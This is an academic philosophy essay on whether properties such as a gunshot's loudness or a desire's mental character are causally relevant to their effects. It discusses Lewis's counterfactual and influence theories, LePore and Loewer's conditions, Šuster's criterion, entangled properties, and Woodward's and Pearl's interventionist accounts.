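In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Adam Elga argued that the ranking fails to give this direction in many ordinary cases involving processes that are irreversible in practice, such as cooking an egg. Suppose Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and at 8:05 it is cooked. If we apply the laws backwards from the exact state of the world at 8:05, we get back to the raw egg. But this depends on an extremely precise arrangement of molecules. If we shift them very slightly, the laws lead back to a different past, in which a cooked egg was already in the pan at 8:00 and Gretta had cracked nothing.

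That past would look bizarre, with heat and matter behaving in ways nobody has ever seen, but it breaks no law. So there is a world that matches ours exactly from five past eight onwards, with only one small miracle at the point where the match begins. Lewis's ranking gives no clear reason to count a world that matches our past and then diverges as closer to ours. If the world with the bizarre past is just as close, we can no longer say that if Gretta had not cracked an egg, there would have been no cooked egg.

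One reply is to stipulate the direction again. Lewis left room for this in the *Postscripts*, where he said that we must keep similarities in the future from counting, "either by fiat" or by tailoring the standards to the world's actual asymmetries. The stipulation gives the right results for barometers and guns, but it gives up Lewis's hope of explaining why the future depends on the past. Another reply is to treat the bizarre past as a departure from actuality almost as serious as a large miracle, because it requires so many coincidences. This reply could still explain the dependence, but its defenders must say which coincidences count without simply listing the ones that run backwards in time. Stipulation seems enough for the silencer problem, which does not require an explanation of time's direction.

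### The loud shot as two events

Causal dependence relates events, whereas Sosa asked about properties. Lewis connects the two by holding that an event has some of its properties essentially. In his 1986 paper "Events", he identified an event with a class containing the region of space and time where it occurs in our world and the regions where it occurs in other possible worlds. A property of an event is essential if the event has that property in every world where it occurs, and accidental otherwise. Nero's fiddling, for example, was only accidentally a fiddling while Rome burned, because he could have given the same performance with the city intact.

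In Lewis's main example, John, who is tense, says "Hello" too loudly, and Fred greets him in return. Lewis argued that John's greeting involves two events. The first is essentially a saying of "Hello" and only accidentally loud, so it could have been quiet. The second is essentially a loud saying of "Hello", so it could not have been quiet. Lewis had once resisted counting both because it seemed like counting the same thing twice, but he changed his mind because their causes and effects differ. John's tension caused the second event but not the first. Fred replied because of the first, not the second, since he might well have heard and returned the greeting even if John had spoken softly. The two events are not identical, but they are not distinct either, because the second cannot occur without the first, and so neither causes the other.

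We can treat the gunshot in the same way. One event is essentially a firing of the bullet and only accidentally loud, and another is essentially a loud firing. The victim would have lived without the first event, but without the second, the gun might still have been fired quietly, and then the victim would have died anyway. So the death depends on the firing but not on the essentially loud firing, though the essentially loud firing may have woken the neighbours.

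To deny that the death depends on the essentially loud firing, Lewis needs to claim only that the victim might still have died without it, which is easier to defend than the claim that he would have. Lewis's ranking does not clearly favour a world with a quiet shot over a world with no shot, because it gives so little weight to approximate resemblance. A tiny miracle could keep the assassin's finger still. A later miracle could muffle the bang instead and preserve slightly more of history, but because the sound spreads in all directions, muffling it might take a more widespread breach of the laws of nature.

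Davidson replied to Sosa that a silenced shot would have been a different event. On Lewis's view, this is true of the event that is essentially loud and false of the one that is not, and "the shot" may refer to either. If the bang is instead a separate event from the bullet's flight, the barometer reasoning applies. Without the bang, the firing would still have propelled the bullet.

Lewis's method is harder to apply to the thirsty man's desire. He thought that a mental state is whatever occupies a certain causal role, and that different things could occupy that role in different worlds. He therefore wrote that no genuine event is essentially a pain. The events that are in fact pains may essentially be firings of neurons. By the same reasoning, no event is essentially a desire, so this case has no counterpart to the essentially loud shot.

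Lewis had a reason for refusing to recognise such events. Suppose that Fred's talking makes Ted laugh. If there were also an event of Fred's talking-or-walking, Ted would not have laughed without it, so it would count as a cause of his laughter. Lewis thought this plainly wrong, and he rejected the supposed event because the ways it could have occurred have too little in common. An event that was essentially a pain would have the same defect, and it would also depend too much on how things work elsewhere in its world. This restriction may be reasonable, but it means that we cannot use Lewis's treatment of the loud shot alone to determine whether a desire moves the hand because it is a desire.

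### How much can an event change?

Jonathan Bennett objected to any appeal to the essences of events. According to his *Précis of Events and their Names*, people ordinarily think "if she hadn't waved" but not "if that wave of hers hadn't occurred", so everyday thought does not settle what a particular wave could have been like. His *Event-causation* describes a man who waves his right hand at an auction, so that the auctioneer thinks he is bidding. If he had not waved his right hand, he would have waved his left, with the same result. If the wave was essentially right-handed, the auctioneer's belief would have arisen without it, so the wave seems not to have caused the belief. If that very wave could have been left-handed, supposing that he had not waved his right hand does not remove the wave.

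Lewis conceded that there is no settled answer to how different an event could have been and still have been the same event. He called an event fragile if a slight change in when or how it happened would have made it a different event, and fragility comes in degrees. When a singer has laryngitis, we can say that the organisers should have postponed the performance or that they should have cancelled it and scheduled another, and mean the same thing. Lewis compared this to asking whether Stanford is in Silicon Valley, since nobody has decided exactly which region has that name.

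Treating every event as very fragile has strange results. Lewis describes a patient who would have died at 4:08, but whose doctor keeps him alive until 4:12. If the death is so fragile that it could not have happened at any other time, then it would not have occurred without the doctor, and the doctor caused it. But if a person's death is the same event whenever and however it happens, then something can cause it only if the person would otherwise have lived forever. The right degree of fragility is presumably somewhere between these extremes, but no particular degree seems right.

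### Influence

Lewis eventually tried to avoid the question. In *Causation as Influence*, first published in a shorter form in 2000, he introduced alterations. An alteration of an event is either a very fragile version of it or a very fragile event similar to it, and Lewis declined to say which. A shot fired a second later is an alteration of the actual shot, whether or not it is the same shot, and the shot exactly as it happened also counts as an alteration.

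He then defined influence. Suppose c and e are distinct events that actually occurred. Then c influences e if there is a substantial range of alterations of c, none too distant from what actually happened, and for each one there is an alteration of e that would have occurred if that alteration of c had occurred. At least some of these alterations of e must differ from each other. Whether, when and how the effect happens thus depends on whether, when and how the cause happens. Lewis compared this to finding out how a machine works by wiggling one part at a time and seeing what else wiggles. As in his 1973 account, he defined causation in terms of chains, so c is a cause of e if a chain of influence leads from c to e.

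Looking at a range of alterations helps with an objection that Pruss (2025) raised in *Causation and counterfactuals*. A cannon fires a rock and breaks a window. A child nearly swapped the rock for a steel water bottle, and would have done so if a single neuron had behaved differently. On Lewis's ranking, the nearest world where the cannon does not fire the rock may be one where it fires the bottle, so the window still breaks. On the 1973 test, the breakage then does not directly depend on the firing of the rock. But if the cannon had fired the rock a little later or at another part of the window, the breakage would have been different. On the influence account, the firing is therefore a cause, even though the bottle might have broken the window instead.

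For the gunshot, suppose that a bullet in the heart kills at once and a bullet in the thigh kills after an hour. The first row below is what actually happened:

| Sound | Aim | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | Heart | At once, from the wound to the heart |
| Silenced | Heart | At once, from the wound to the heart |
| Loud | Thigh | After an hour, from loss of blood |
| Silenced | Thigh | After an hour, from loss of blood |
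| Loud | Wide | None |
| Silenced | Wide | None |

Strictly, influence relates whole events, and the shot as a whole influences the death. To isolate the loudness, we have to limit the alterations we consider. Lewis suggested something like this when he discussed proposals to divide events into aspects. He thought that talking about an event as being of a certain kind amounts to restricting which alterations are relevant. If we vary only the sound, the death in the table stays the same, so loudness has no influence. Aim does have influence, because varying it alone changes when and how the death happens, or prevents it.

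The same restriction helps with an example of Michael McDermott's. A right-handed man means to set off a bomb, but a dog bites off his right forefinger. He uses his left hand, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to set off the bomb with his left hand, and his setting it off caused the explosion, so by the chain rule the bite was a cause of the explosion. Lewis accepted this with some ambivalence, but he also noted that the two steps in such a chain may involve different features of the middle event. The bite affected which hand the man used, but that feature, like the loudness of the shot, made no difference to the effect.

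### Do the sound waves count?

The table is not quite accurate, because the sound waves from a loud shot push harder on the victim's body than those from a silenced shot. Suppose the bang peaks at 160 decibels one metre from the gun. It drops to about 134 decibels by the time it reaches a victim twenty metres away, which is a brief change of about a thousandth of normal air pressure. A silencer that cuts the noise by 30 decibels reduces that change to about a thirtieth of its size, so some molecules in the body will move differently. If we describe the death in enough detail, its manner depends on the loudness.

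Lewis saw that tiny influences of this sort are everywhere. A distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of a rock thrown at a bottle, and so alters how the bottle shatters. He answered that we can usually neglect such differences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust. He admitted that this is not always enough, because a genuine cause can also make only a minute difference. In those cases he relied on comparison. One event may influence the effect far more than another, and we speak of this difference in degree as if it were all or nothing.

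The comparison is easy for the gunshot. Turning the gun by one degree moves the bullet's path by about 35 centimetres at twenty metres. Even a hundredth of a degree moves it by 3.5 millimetres, which probably changes the wound more than removing the bang entirely would. But angles and decibels have no common scale, and Lewis offered no general way to decide when an alteration is "not too distant." He could say that loudness is negligible here because almost any reasonable comparison gives that result. In a closer case, his definition might not give an answer.

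Loudness can also matter in other circumstances. If the bullet travels slower than sound, the victim may hear the bang and duck. The loudness then affects where the bullet strikes and may determine whether the victim dies. This result seems right, and it means that the irrelevance of loudness is specific to Sosa's shot.

If loudness does have a little influence, though, Lewis cannot say that it is strictly irrelevant to the death, only that it matters very little compared with aim. This may disappoint anyone who wants a sharp line between relevant and irrelevant properties. One way to restore the line is to describe the effect less specifically. If the question is only whether the victim died, and not exactly how, the sound waves make no difference.

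### Strevens's colliding balls

Goh (2020), in *Strevens's Counterexample to Lewis's "Causation as Influence", and Degrees of Causation*, describes a case proposed by Michael Strevens in which a cause seems to have no influence on its effect. Sylvie and Bruno fire identical lead balls at a jar. Bruno aims straight at it, while Sylvie aims so that her ball would ricochet twice before hitting it. The balls collide in mid-air and exchange paths and spins exactly. Sylvie's ball then shatters the jar, and Bruno's flies off along the path hers would have taken.

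Sylvie's firing surely helped to cause the shattering. But if she had fired a millisecond earlier or aimed slightly to one side, the balls would have missed each other, and Bruno's would have hit the jar at the same moment and in the same way. So changing when or how she fired makes no difference to the shattering. Strevens argued that no chain of influence connects the two either. Changing the position of Sylvie's ball before the collision prevents the collision, and Bruno's ball breaks the jar. Changing her firing makes no difference to whether a ball is on the direct path afterwards, because Bruno's would have been there instead. Lewis cannot easily object that it would have been the wrong person's ball, because on his theory events are mainly a matter of what happens within a region, and whose ball it is depends on what happened elsewhere.

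Sungho Choi replied that Strevens had considered too few alterations. If Sylvie's ball had been heavier or a different shape just before the collision, the balls would still have collided, but the jar would have shattered differently. Her firing influenced the ball's state at that moment, and that state influenced the shattering, so a chain of influence connects her firing to the shattering. Choi found another chain through the ball's state after the collision, because firing a ball with a different surface or electric charge would have changed that state. If he is right, Lewis's theory counts Sylvie's firing as a cause.

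Goh accepts Choi's points for the sake of argument but thinks a problem remains. Intuitively, Sylvie's firing is at least as much a cause of the shattering as Bruno's. But changes to the timing or direction of Bruno's firing, or to the mass or shape of his ball, would have affected the shattering directly, whereas Sylvie's firing influences it only through a chain. Goh argues that a chain can transmit no more influence than its weaker link. In each of Choi's chains, only two kinds of alteration get through that link, compared with four for Bruno. Lewis's theory therefore seems to make Bruno's firing more of a cause than Sylvie's.

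Someone might accept that result, since the jar would have shattered slightly later if Bruno had not fired, whereas nothing about the shattering would have changed if Sylvie had not fired. Goh answers with a case of two poisoners. The first uses a poison that stops the heart, and the second uses a slower poison that stops the breathing. Each poison neutralises the other, but the victim is allergic to another ingredient of the heart poison. The allergic reaction stops her breathing, and she dies at exactly the time the second poisoner planned. The first poison killed her, even though her death would have been just the same without it, and she would have died earlier without the second.

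Another possible reply is that causation has no degrees. An event is a cause once its influence passes some threshold, and further influence doesn't make it more of a cause. Goh doubts that anyone could set the threshold without making it up case by case, and points out that courts sometimes divide liability by how much each defendant contributed to a harm. Lewis said that influence comes in degrees.

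Counting kinds of alteration is a crude way to measure degrees of influence. Lewis called these degrees rough and multidimensional, and he never proposed measuring them this way. He also gave no rule for measuring the strength of a chain. So Goh's argument may refute only one way of completing the theory. But Lewis needs some way of completing it, because he relied on degrees of influence to dismiss the distant planet, and the same reasoning keeps the sound of the gunshot from counting.

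## Testing a property by imagining the event without it

Lewis isolated the loudness of a shot by limiting which alterations of the shot count. LePore and Loewer asked about properties more directly. In "Mind Matters", the 1987 paper in which they defended Davidson, they considered a cause c with a property F and an effect e with a property G. As Raymont reports, they held that c's being F is causally relevant to e's being G if:

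- c causes e.
- c is F and e is G.
- If c had not been F, e would not have been G.
- c's being F and e's being G are logically and metaphysically independent.

For the thirsty man, c is the event in his brain, F is its being a desire for a drink, e is the movement of his arm, and G is its being a reaching for a glass. The third condition matters most. In LePore and Loewer's example, someone opens the fridge because she wants a Coke and believes there is one inside. In the nearest worlds where she lacks that desire and belief, she doesn't open the fridge. They thought a psychological law with exceptions was enough to support this counterfactual, and they used strict laws only to explain why c caused e at all.

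The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the account is not circular even though its first condition uses the word "cause", because it defines the relevance of properties and takes causation between events for granted. The first condition also rules out the barometer, whose fall does not cause the storm. The fourth condition excludes properties that guarantee the effect by definition. For example, an explosion's being "what destroyed the bridge over the River Kwai" cannot be relevant to the destruction of that bridge. F and G pass this condition if c could have been F without e being G, and e could have been G without c being F.

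Loudness should fail the third condition, but it may not. As Šuster explains, LePore and Loewer count "c was not F" as true both in worlds where c occurs without F and in worlds where c does not occur. "The shot was not loud" is therefore true if the gun has a silencer and also if nobody fires. If the nearest such world has a silenced shot, the victim still dies and loudness fails the condition. If it has no shot, the victim lives and loudness meets the condition. Lewis's ranking does not clearly place either world nearer. Sosa avoided this problem by explicitly supposing that there was still a shot.

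### The screening condition

LePore and Loewer thought that Sosa was relying on a fifth condition, that c has no property F* such that, if c had been F* and not F, e would still have been G. If c has such a property, F* "screens off" F from G, in a counterfactual sense rather than Reichenbach's probabilistic one. The counterfactual doesn't count if it is true only because its "if" clause is impossible. In Sosa's example, the shot's ballistic properties screen off its loudness from the death, and he argued that the neural properties of the man's desire likewise screen off its being a desire.

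LePore and Loewer replied that the same argument works in reverse. Suppose the event that is the man's desire had still been that desire but had lacked its exact neural property, N. Many neural states can realise the same desire, so a slightly different pattern of firing would presumably have realised it, and his hand would still have moved. Being a desire then screens off N from the movement. If Sosa's condition makes the desire irrelevant, it makes N irrelevant too, and the event seems to have moved the hand in virtue of none of its properties.

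Their other example is a hurricane called Donald, which floods the streets of a coastal town. Donald consists of air and water molecules moving in some complicated way, P. If the molecules had not moved in exactly that way, they would have moved in a very similar way, and the streets would still have flooded. The fifth condition therefore makes the motion of the molecules irrelevant to the flood. LePore and Loewer found this absurd, so they dropped the condition and, with it, Sosa's argument against desires.

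They were right that the condition, as they stated it, is too strong. Šuster thinks it leaves no relevant properties at all. When a stone breaks a bottle, a slightly heavier stone would have broken it too, and so would a much lighter one thrown harder, so even the stone's mass fails the condition. But the hurricane is also a problem for LePore and Loewer's third condition. If Donald would still have flooded the streets without P, then P fails that condition regardless of screening. They can avoid this problem if their four conditions are only sufficient for relevance, which is how the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry presents them. P might then be relevant in another way, through strict laws. Šuster, however, states the account with "if and only if", and on that version failing the third condition makes P irrelevant.

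### Removing a property or changing it slightly

The hurricane argument assumes that imagining Hurricane Donald without P means imagining it with a property very like P. Donald Nute had raised the same difficulty for events in 1980. In his example, someone cuts a cord at a particular point, and the weight hanging from it falls. Nute assumed that a cut at any other point would have been a different event. He argued that in the nearest world without the actual cut, someone would probably have cut the cord a little higher or lower, and the weight would still have fallen. So the cut caused the fall, although the fall did not depend on it. David Braun made the corresponding objection about properties in 1995. If a note had lacked its actual amplitude, it might well have had a similar one, and would then still have broken the glass.

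Lewis answered this sort of objection by refusing to replace the event we imagine away with "a barely different event." He thought that counterfactuals that make this substitution seem false and would undermine any counterfactual analysis of causation. To find out whether the cutting mattered, we suppose that nobody cut the cord anywhere. Šuster applies the same policy to properties, as Terence Horgan had in 1989, and argues that LePore and Loewer misread Sosa by ignoring it. Sosa meant us to suppose that my desire had not been a desire at all, rather than that it had been a slightly different desire.

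Applying the policy to properties instead of events takes some care. Fitting a silencer replaces a loud shot with an almost identical quiet one, which Lewis told us not to do when testing events. But if we removed the shot along with its loudness, we could not tell which of them the death depended on. So we have to remove the property completely while keeping as much as possible of the event that had it.

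Šuster tries to state this precisely in an amended criterion. By this criterion, c's being F is irrelevant to e's being G if c has some actual property F* that passes the following test. Suppose that c had no property of F's kind, or had a considerably different one, but was still F*, with everything else as similar as possible. Then e would still have been G. The test allows for a considerably different property because some kinds of property cannot be removed outright. A stone with no mass would not be a stone, but a stone could have had a tenth of its actual mass. Requiring F* to be an *actual* property prevents anyone from inventing a substitute, as LePore and Loewer did when they replaced Donald's molecular motion with a new one.

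The two ways of imagining an event without a property give these results:

| Property | If it had been slightly different | If it had been absent or very different |
|---|---|---|
| The shot's loudness | The victim dies | The victim dies |
| The bullet's speed | The victim dies | The victim lives |
| The meaning of the soprano's words | The glass breaks | The glass breaks |
| The amplitude of her note | The glass breaks | The glass survives |
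| The motion of the hurricane's molecules | The streets flood | The streets stay dry, according to Šuster |

Larger changes distinguish the shot's loudness from the bullet's speed, and the meaning of the words from the amplitude of the note, but slight changes don't. Šuster's reading is therefore the better one for Sosa's and Dretske's examples.

It is harder to say how large the change should be. Suppose that the bullet travels at 350 metres per second and would kill at any speed above 100. Halving its speed is a large change by most standards, but the victim still dies. To show that speed matters, we have to slow the bullet to less than a third of its actual speed, and we know this only because we already know what speed is lethal. A small change is enough for the pitch of the soprano's note, because a wine glass resonates within such a narrow range that a note one semitone away would probably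 leave it intact. Šuster accepts that nothing fixes the amount in advance. He contrasts an ordinary door, which opens to almost any push, with a tomb that opens for Indiana Jones only if he applies an exact force at a specific angle in the right light.

The last row of the table is the least secure. Šuster takes LePore and Loewer to identify being a hurricane with having P, so removing P removes the hurricane, and there is no flood. He adds that a considerably different motion of the molecules might or might not have caused a flood. But Donald would have been a hurricane even if every molecule in it had been somewhere else. If being a hurricane with certain winds and rainfall is a separate property from P, Donald actually has that property, and it can serve as F*. We can then rearrange the molecules completely while keeping the winds and rain, and the streets will still flood. P is then irrelevant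 by Šuster's own criterion, unless a complete rearrangement of the molecules doesn't count as a considerable difference.

Šuster faces the same problem with the brain. To stop the desire from screening off its neural basis, he denies that a desire with completely different neural properties would have moved the hand. He says we are not supposed to imagine Sosa made of wires and silicon chips, because that departs too far from the actual event. That seems fair for silicon, but a desire could differ neurally in many ways that are more than slight and don't require a new sort of body. In some of these cases, a largely different set of neurons might do the same job, and Šuster would then have to count the original set as irrelevant. The asymmetry he wants between neurons and desires depends on a measure of difference that he hasn't given.

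### Sleeping pills, smoke and a metal rod

Other critics think that LePore and Loewer's conditions are too easy to satisfy. Raymont's example is Mort, who takes a sleeping pill and falls asleep. The pill has a tendency to cause sleep, and without that tendency Mort would have stayed awake. The tendency also satisfies the fourth condition, because sleeping pills sometimes fail. Yet Raymont, following Ned Block, argued that the tendency cannot produce the sleep. Having the tendency is just having some chemical property or other that produces sleep, so it is the chemical property that puts Mort to sleep. Citing the tendency still explains a little, because it rules out that Mort simply dozed off after a bad night.

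Strengthening the fourth condition to exclude tendencies might also exclude desires, since many philosophers define desires partly by what they typically cause. LePore and Loewer could instead accept that the pill's tendency is relevant, which is much less strange than accepting that a shot's loudness is. Mort's pill is therefore not a clear counterexample.

The example of a fire melting wax is clearer, because everyone agrees that the fire's smoke is irrelevant to the melting. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry credits the underlying objection to Braun, Brian McLaughlin and Jaegwon Kim. The fire causes the melting, the fire is smoky, and a smoky fire and melted wax can each occur without the other. If the wax also would not have melted without the smoke, the smoke satisfies all four conditions. This last condition seems to be met because smoke accompanies fire as reliably as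 heat does. A person's movements might likewise depend on her mental properties even if those properties are irrelevant to causing them.

Lewis's ban on backtracking does handle this example, because it keeps the fire burning when we remove the smoke. Removing the smoke doesn't require breaking a law of nature, since dry wood with a good draught burns with very little smoke and would melt the wax at least as well.

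But the ban helps only when the irrelevant property appears later than whatever it accompanies, or is an effect of it. Šuster describes a case of Block's in which neither is true. A metal rod connects a fire to a bomb. At first the rod conducts too little heat to set off the bomb, but then someone alters its composition so that it conducts heat better, and the bomb explodes. The same free electrons carry heat and electric charge through a metal, so the rod's electrical conductivity rises along with its thermal conductivity (the Wiedemann-Franz law). The rise in electrical conductivity has nothing to do with the explosion. To apply the test, we have to ask whether the bomb would have exploded without that rise.

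Šuster would keep the flow of heat and give up the law that connects the two conductivities, just as Lewis kept the low pressure and let the barometer malfunction. But Lewis's ranking doesn't seem to support this. A tiny breach of law in somebody's brain could have prevented the change to the rod. Letting the heat through without the matching electrical change would require a breach throughout the rod for as long as the heat was flowing, and Lewis's first priority was to avoid widespread breaches. The nearest world without the electrical change is then one where nobody altered the rod and nothing exploded. So electrical conductivity satisfies the third condition, and we can show this without inferring a change in a cause from a change in its effect.

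A better way to separate the two properties is to imagine a diamond rod, since diamond conducts heat several times better than copper but hardly conducts electricity. The bomb would still have exploded though the rod had almost no electrical conductivity, so thermal conductivity screens off electrical conductivity from the explosion. LePore and Loewer rejected this kind of reasoning when they dropped the fifth condition. Under their third condition, what else changes along with the property depends on the nearest world. Sosa's supposition specifies what stays the same, and we need to specify that to exclude the rod's electrical conductivity.

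### Suppositions that could not be true

The diamond rod example works because a material can conduct heat without conducting electricity. We can't separate a property in this way from what we hold fixed if it supervenes on it. Suppose someone feeds the picture with dots in just the four corners to the machine that lights a lamp for symmetrical pictures. To test the symmetry as Sosa tested loudness, we would have to imagine the dots staying exactly where they were while the picture ceased to be symmetrical, which is impossible. By Lewis's rule, any counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true, so "the lamp would still have lit" and "the lamp would not have lit" are both true. This is why the fifth condition requires the counterfactual to be true for some reason other than an impossible "if" clause.

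The opposite supposition makes sense. If the picture had been symmetrical but had not had dots in just the four corners, it would have had one of the other 31 symmetrical arrangements, and the lamp would have lit. So the symmetry screens off the exact arrangement, but not the other way round. LePore and Loewer's third condition also favours the symmetry, because a picture without it must have one of the 480 asymmetrical arrangements, none of which lights the lamp.

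If being a desire supervenes on the neural facts, Sosa's argument has the same defect, and Šuster reports that Nick Zangwill dismissed it for this reason in 1996. Stephen Yablo used the same kind of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. In his example, he decides to ring a doorbell and presses the button, and the bell would still have rung if his decision had taken a somewhat different neural form. He took this as a reason to credit the decision with the ringing, and it became part of his case for proportionality.

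Šuster replies that we can sensibly suppose that the metal rod's thermal conductivity rose alone, even though a law of nature forbids it. If desires and neural states are connected only by a law of nature, we can suspend that law too, and Sosa's supposition makes sense. This answer is reasonable if the connection between mind and brain is like the one between the two conductivities. It fails if the connection is like the one between the dots and the symmetry, because a picture with dots in just the four corners would still have the symmetry if we suspended the laws of nature. Šuster admits that the answer is unclear if the impossibility is of this stronger kind, and he ends by describing a clash of intuitions between the counterfactual test and supervenience.

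Sosa's supposition may still be possible for one part of a desire, its content. According to externalism, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Suppose that the thirsty man wants water. If he had grown up on a planet whose lakes held some other clear, drinkable liquid, the same neural state would have been a desire for that liquid. What he wants could therefore differ without any difference in his brain, and his hand would presumably still reach out. *It Is What You Think* describes the resulting worry that a mental event would have had its usual effect even without its content, provided its neurological properties were intact. Content would then be like the genuineness of a dollar bill in a drinks machine, where a good enough forgery also gets the drink (the comparison comes from the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry).

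LePore and Loewer's conditions lead to the opposite verdict. In the nearest world where the man does not want water, he grew up on the same planet but isn't thirsty, and his hand stays still. So the content of his desire passes the third condition and fails the fifth. The man on the other planet still wants a drink, so the comparison shows at most that it makes no difference which of the two liquids he wants, not that content makes no difference at all.

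### Entangled properties

Gómez Sánchez (2024), in *Does matter mind content?*, argues that cases like the metal rod reveal a general weakness in this way of defending the causal relevance of content. LePore and Loewer stated a counterfactual condition that was supposed to be sufficient for causal relevance, then showed that the content of beliefs and desires meets it. Others have since done the same with more elaborate conditions. She objects that an irrelevant property can meet even the most sophisticated of these conditions if it varies with a relevant property in certain ways, which she calls entanglement.

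The picture machine shows how this can happen without laws of nature. Suppose it compares each cell with the cell opposite and never counts the dots in a row. A picture that looks the same after a half turn always has as many dots in its top row as in its bottom row. Without equal rows, the picture would not have been symmetrical, and the lamp would have stayed dark. So having equal rows satisfies the third condition, although the machine never checks for it. The fifth condition cannot exclude it either, because no picture can be symmetrical in this way without having equal rows.

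We could exclude equal rows by also requiring the property to be enough for the effect. Of the 512 possible pictures, 160 have equal rows, and only 32 of those light the lamp. But this would not exclude the property of having a symmetrical negative, where a picture's negative is made by swapping its dots and blanks. Every symmetrical picture has a symmetrical negative, and no other picture does. Whatever we suppose about one property holds for the other, so no counterfactual about the lamp can separate them. In the case of the pictures, they may be a single property under two descriptions, but that is much less plausible for a belief's content and whatever neural property varies with it.

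Gómez Sánchez argues that entanglement also threatens more recent defences of content that rely on interventions. She thinks that neither proportionality nor an appeal to naturalness (the idea that some properties mark real divisions in the world and others do not) easily solves the problem. She suggests that defenders of content may have to focus less on patterns of counterfactuals and more on the lawful psychological generalisations that explain them.

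This brings back laws that allow exceptions, such as Fodor's, but the generalisation must now explain why the counterfactuals are true as well as connect the property with the effect. "Loud shots pierce the plate" makes the connection but does not explain the counterfactuals, because the powder charge accounts for both the noise and the hole. A critic can likewise argue that if neural laws explain why people who want a drink reach for one, the psychological generalisation may be no more fundamental than the one about loud shots. A defender of content then has to show that the neurons explain the generalisation by realising the desire, as the dots realise the symmetry, rather than by producing the desire and the movement separately, as the powder produces the noise and the hole.

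## Interventions: changing one thing and holding the rest fixed

An armourer who wonders whether loud shots pierce steel because they are loud can muffle the gun, leave the powder and the bullet alone, and see whether the plate still gets a hole. She doesn't have to work out which possible world is nearest. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, built a theory of causation around experiments of this kind in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. In his theory, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y's values. X and Y are variables, such as whether a shot is loud or how fast a bullet travels. The theory suits the silencer problem because a variable can stand for a single property of an event, so we don't have to decide whether a quiet shot would have been the same event as the loud one.

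Woodward's full definition is relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while we hold every other variable in the set fixed. X is a contributing cause if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while we hold fixed everything off that chain. Blanchard (2023) reports in *The causal efficacy of composites* that Woodward later added that X is a cause of Y without qualification if it is a direct or contributing cause relative to at least one set.

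### What counts as an intervention

Let I be whatever we use to change X. For I to be an intervention variable on X with respect to Y, Woodward required four things:

- I causes X.
- At some settings of I, X depends only on I and no longer on its other causes.
- Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
- I is statistically independent of anything that causes Y by a path that does not go through X.

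The third condition excludes placebo effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an experimenter gives patients a useless drug, and they recover faster because of the placebo effect. Taking the drug is then correlated with recovery but doesn't cause it. The fourth condition excludes cases where an experimenter checks the atmospheric pressure and then sets a barometer's dial by hand to match. Storms would still follow low readings, even though the dial doesn't affect the weather.

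Both experimenters may have acted freely. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. These examples show why freedom isn't enough. Woodward instead defined interventions by their causal connections, so a natural process that involves no humans can also be an intervention.

Woodward's conditions use the word "cause", so he cannot reduce causation to something else, as Lewis hoped to. His theory is still informative, because an experimenter can test whether the dial affects storms without already knowing the answer. She does need to know what moved her hand and whether her action affects the weather by another route. Woodward also avoids Elga's objection about the cooked egg, because he doesn't try to derive the direction of causation from a ranking of worlds.

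### The do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave interventions a mathematical form. He represents a causal system as a set of equations, each with one variable on the left and its direct causes on the right. Each equation stands for a mechanism that could be disrupted without affecting the others. To intervene on X, we replace the equation for X with X = x and leave the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this operation as do(X = x).

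Setting a variable is different from observing it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability if we make X equal x. In the earlier figures for the barometer, there was a storm on about 72 per cent of the days when the mercury fell. If someone forces the mercury down on a randomly chosen day, the chance of a storm is the overall rate, 620 days in 2,000, or 31 per cent. The mercury no longer responds to the pressure, so it is no longer evidence about the weather.

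### The gunshot in equations

For the gunshot, we can use five variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. F is whether the gun fires, S is whether it has a silencer, L is whether there is a loud bang, B is whether a bullet flies into the victim at a lethal speed, and D is whether the victim dies. Ignoring misfires and bad aim, the equations are:

- L = F × (1 − S)
- B = F
- D = B

In Sosa's example, F is 1 and S is 0, so L, B and D are all 1. To intervene on the loudness, we replace the first equation with L = 0. The gun still fires, the bullet still flies and the victim still dies. If we replace the second equation with B = 0 instead, the bang is as loud as before but the victim lives. LePore and Loewer's test left it unclear whether "the shot was not loud" meant a quiet shot or no shot at all. Pearl's operation gives a quiet shot, because it disconnects L from F without changing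 F.

Observing the loudness is another matter. Imagine a large number of cases in which the assassin fires half the time and one gun in five has a silencer, whether or not he fires it. The probabilities of death are then as follows:

| | If we observe it | If we bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Loud bang | 1 | 0.5 |
| No loud bang | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Bullet in flight | 1 | 1 |
| No bullet in flight | 0 | 0 |

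A neighbour who hears the bang has excellent evidence that someone has died. If he plays a recording of a bang at a random moment, he learns nothing about the victim and doesn't harm her.

Observations alone might not reveal this difference. If nobody ever used a silencer, L would always equal B, and "D = L" would fit the data as well as "D = B". The equations differ only in what they predict about interventions, since "D = L" implies that muffling the gun would save the victim. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry makes the same point with two sets of linear equations that imply the same correlations but different causal structures.

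Woodward's theory also helps with Šuster's problem of how large a change to imagine. A slightly slower bullet would still kill, but the theory requires only that *some* intervention on the speed would change the outcome, and slowing the bullet to 50 metres per second would. But loudness also meets this condition once L can take more than two values, because the pressure wave from a loud enough bang would kill by itself.

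We can avoid that result by asking about a particular change. On one definition in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry, the causal effect of changing X from x to x′, in given circumstances, is the difference between the values Y would have under the two settings. Reducing the bang from 160 decibels to 130 has no effect on whether Sosa's victim dies, whatever a much larger explosion would do. The faint push of the sound waves doesn't matter either, because D represents only whether she dies.

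### How good an intervention is a silencer?

Fitting a silencer intervenes on loudness, and in the equations it meets all of Woodward's conditions. It keeps L at 0 whether or not the gun fires, and S affects D only through L, if at all. In real shootings, the conditions might not all hold. If professional killers use silencers more often than amateurs and also aim better, silenced shots will be deadlier on average, even though the silence doesn't make them so.

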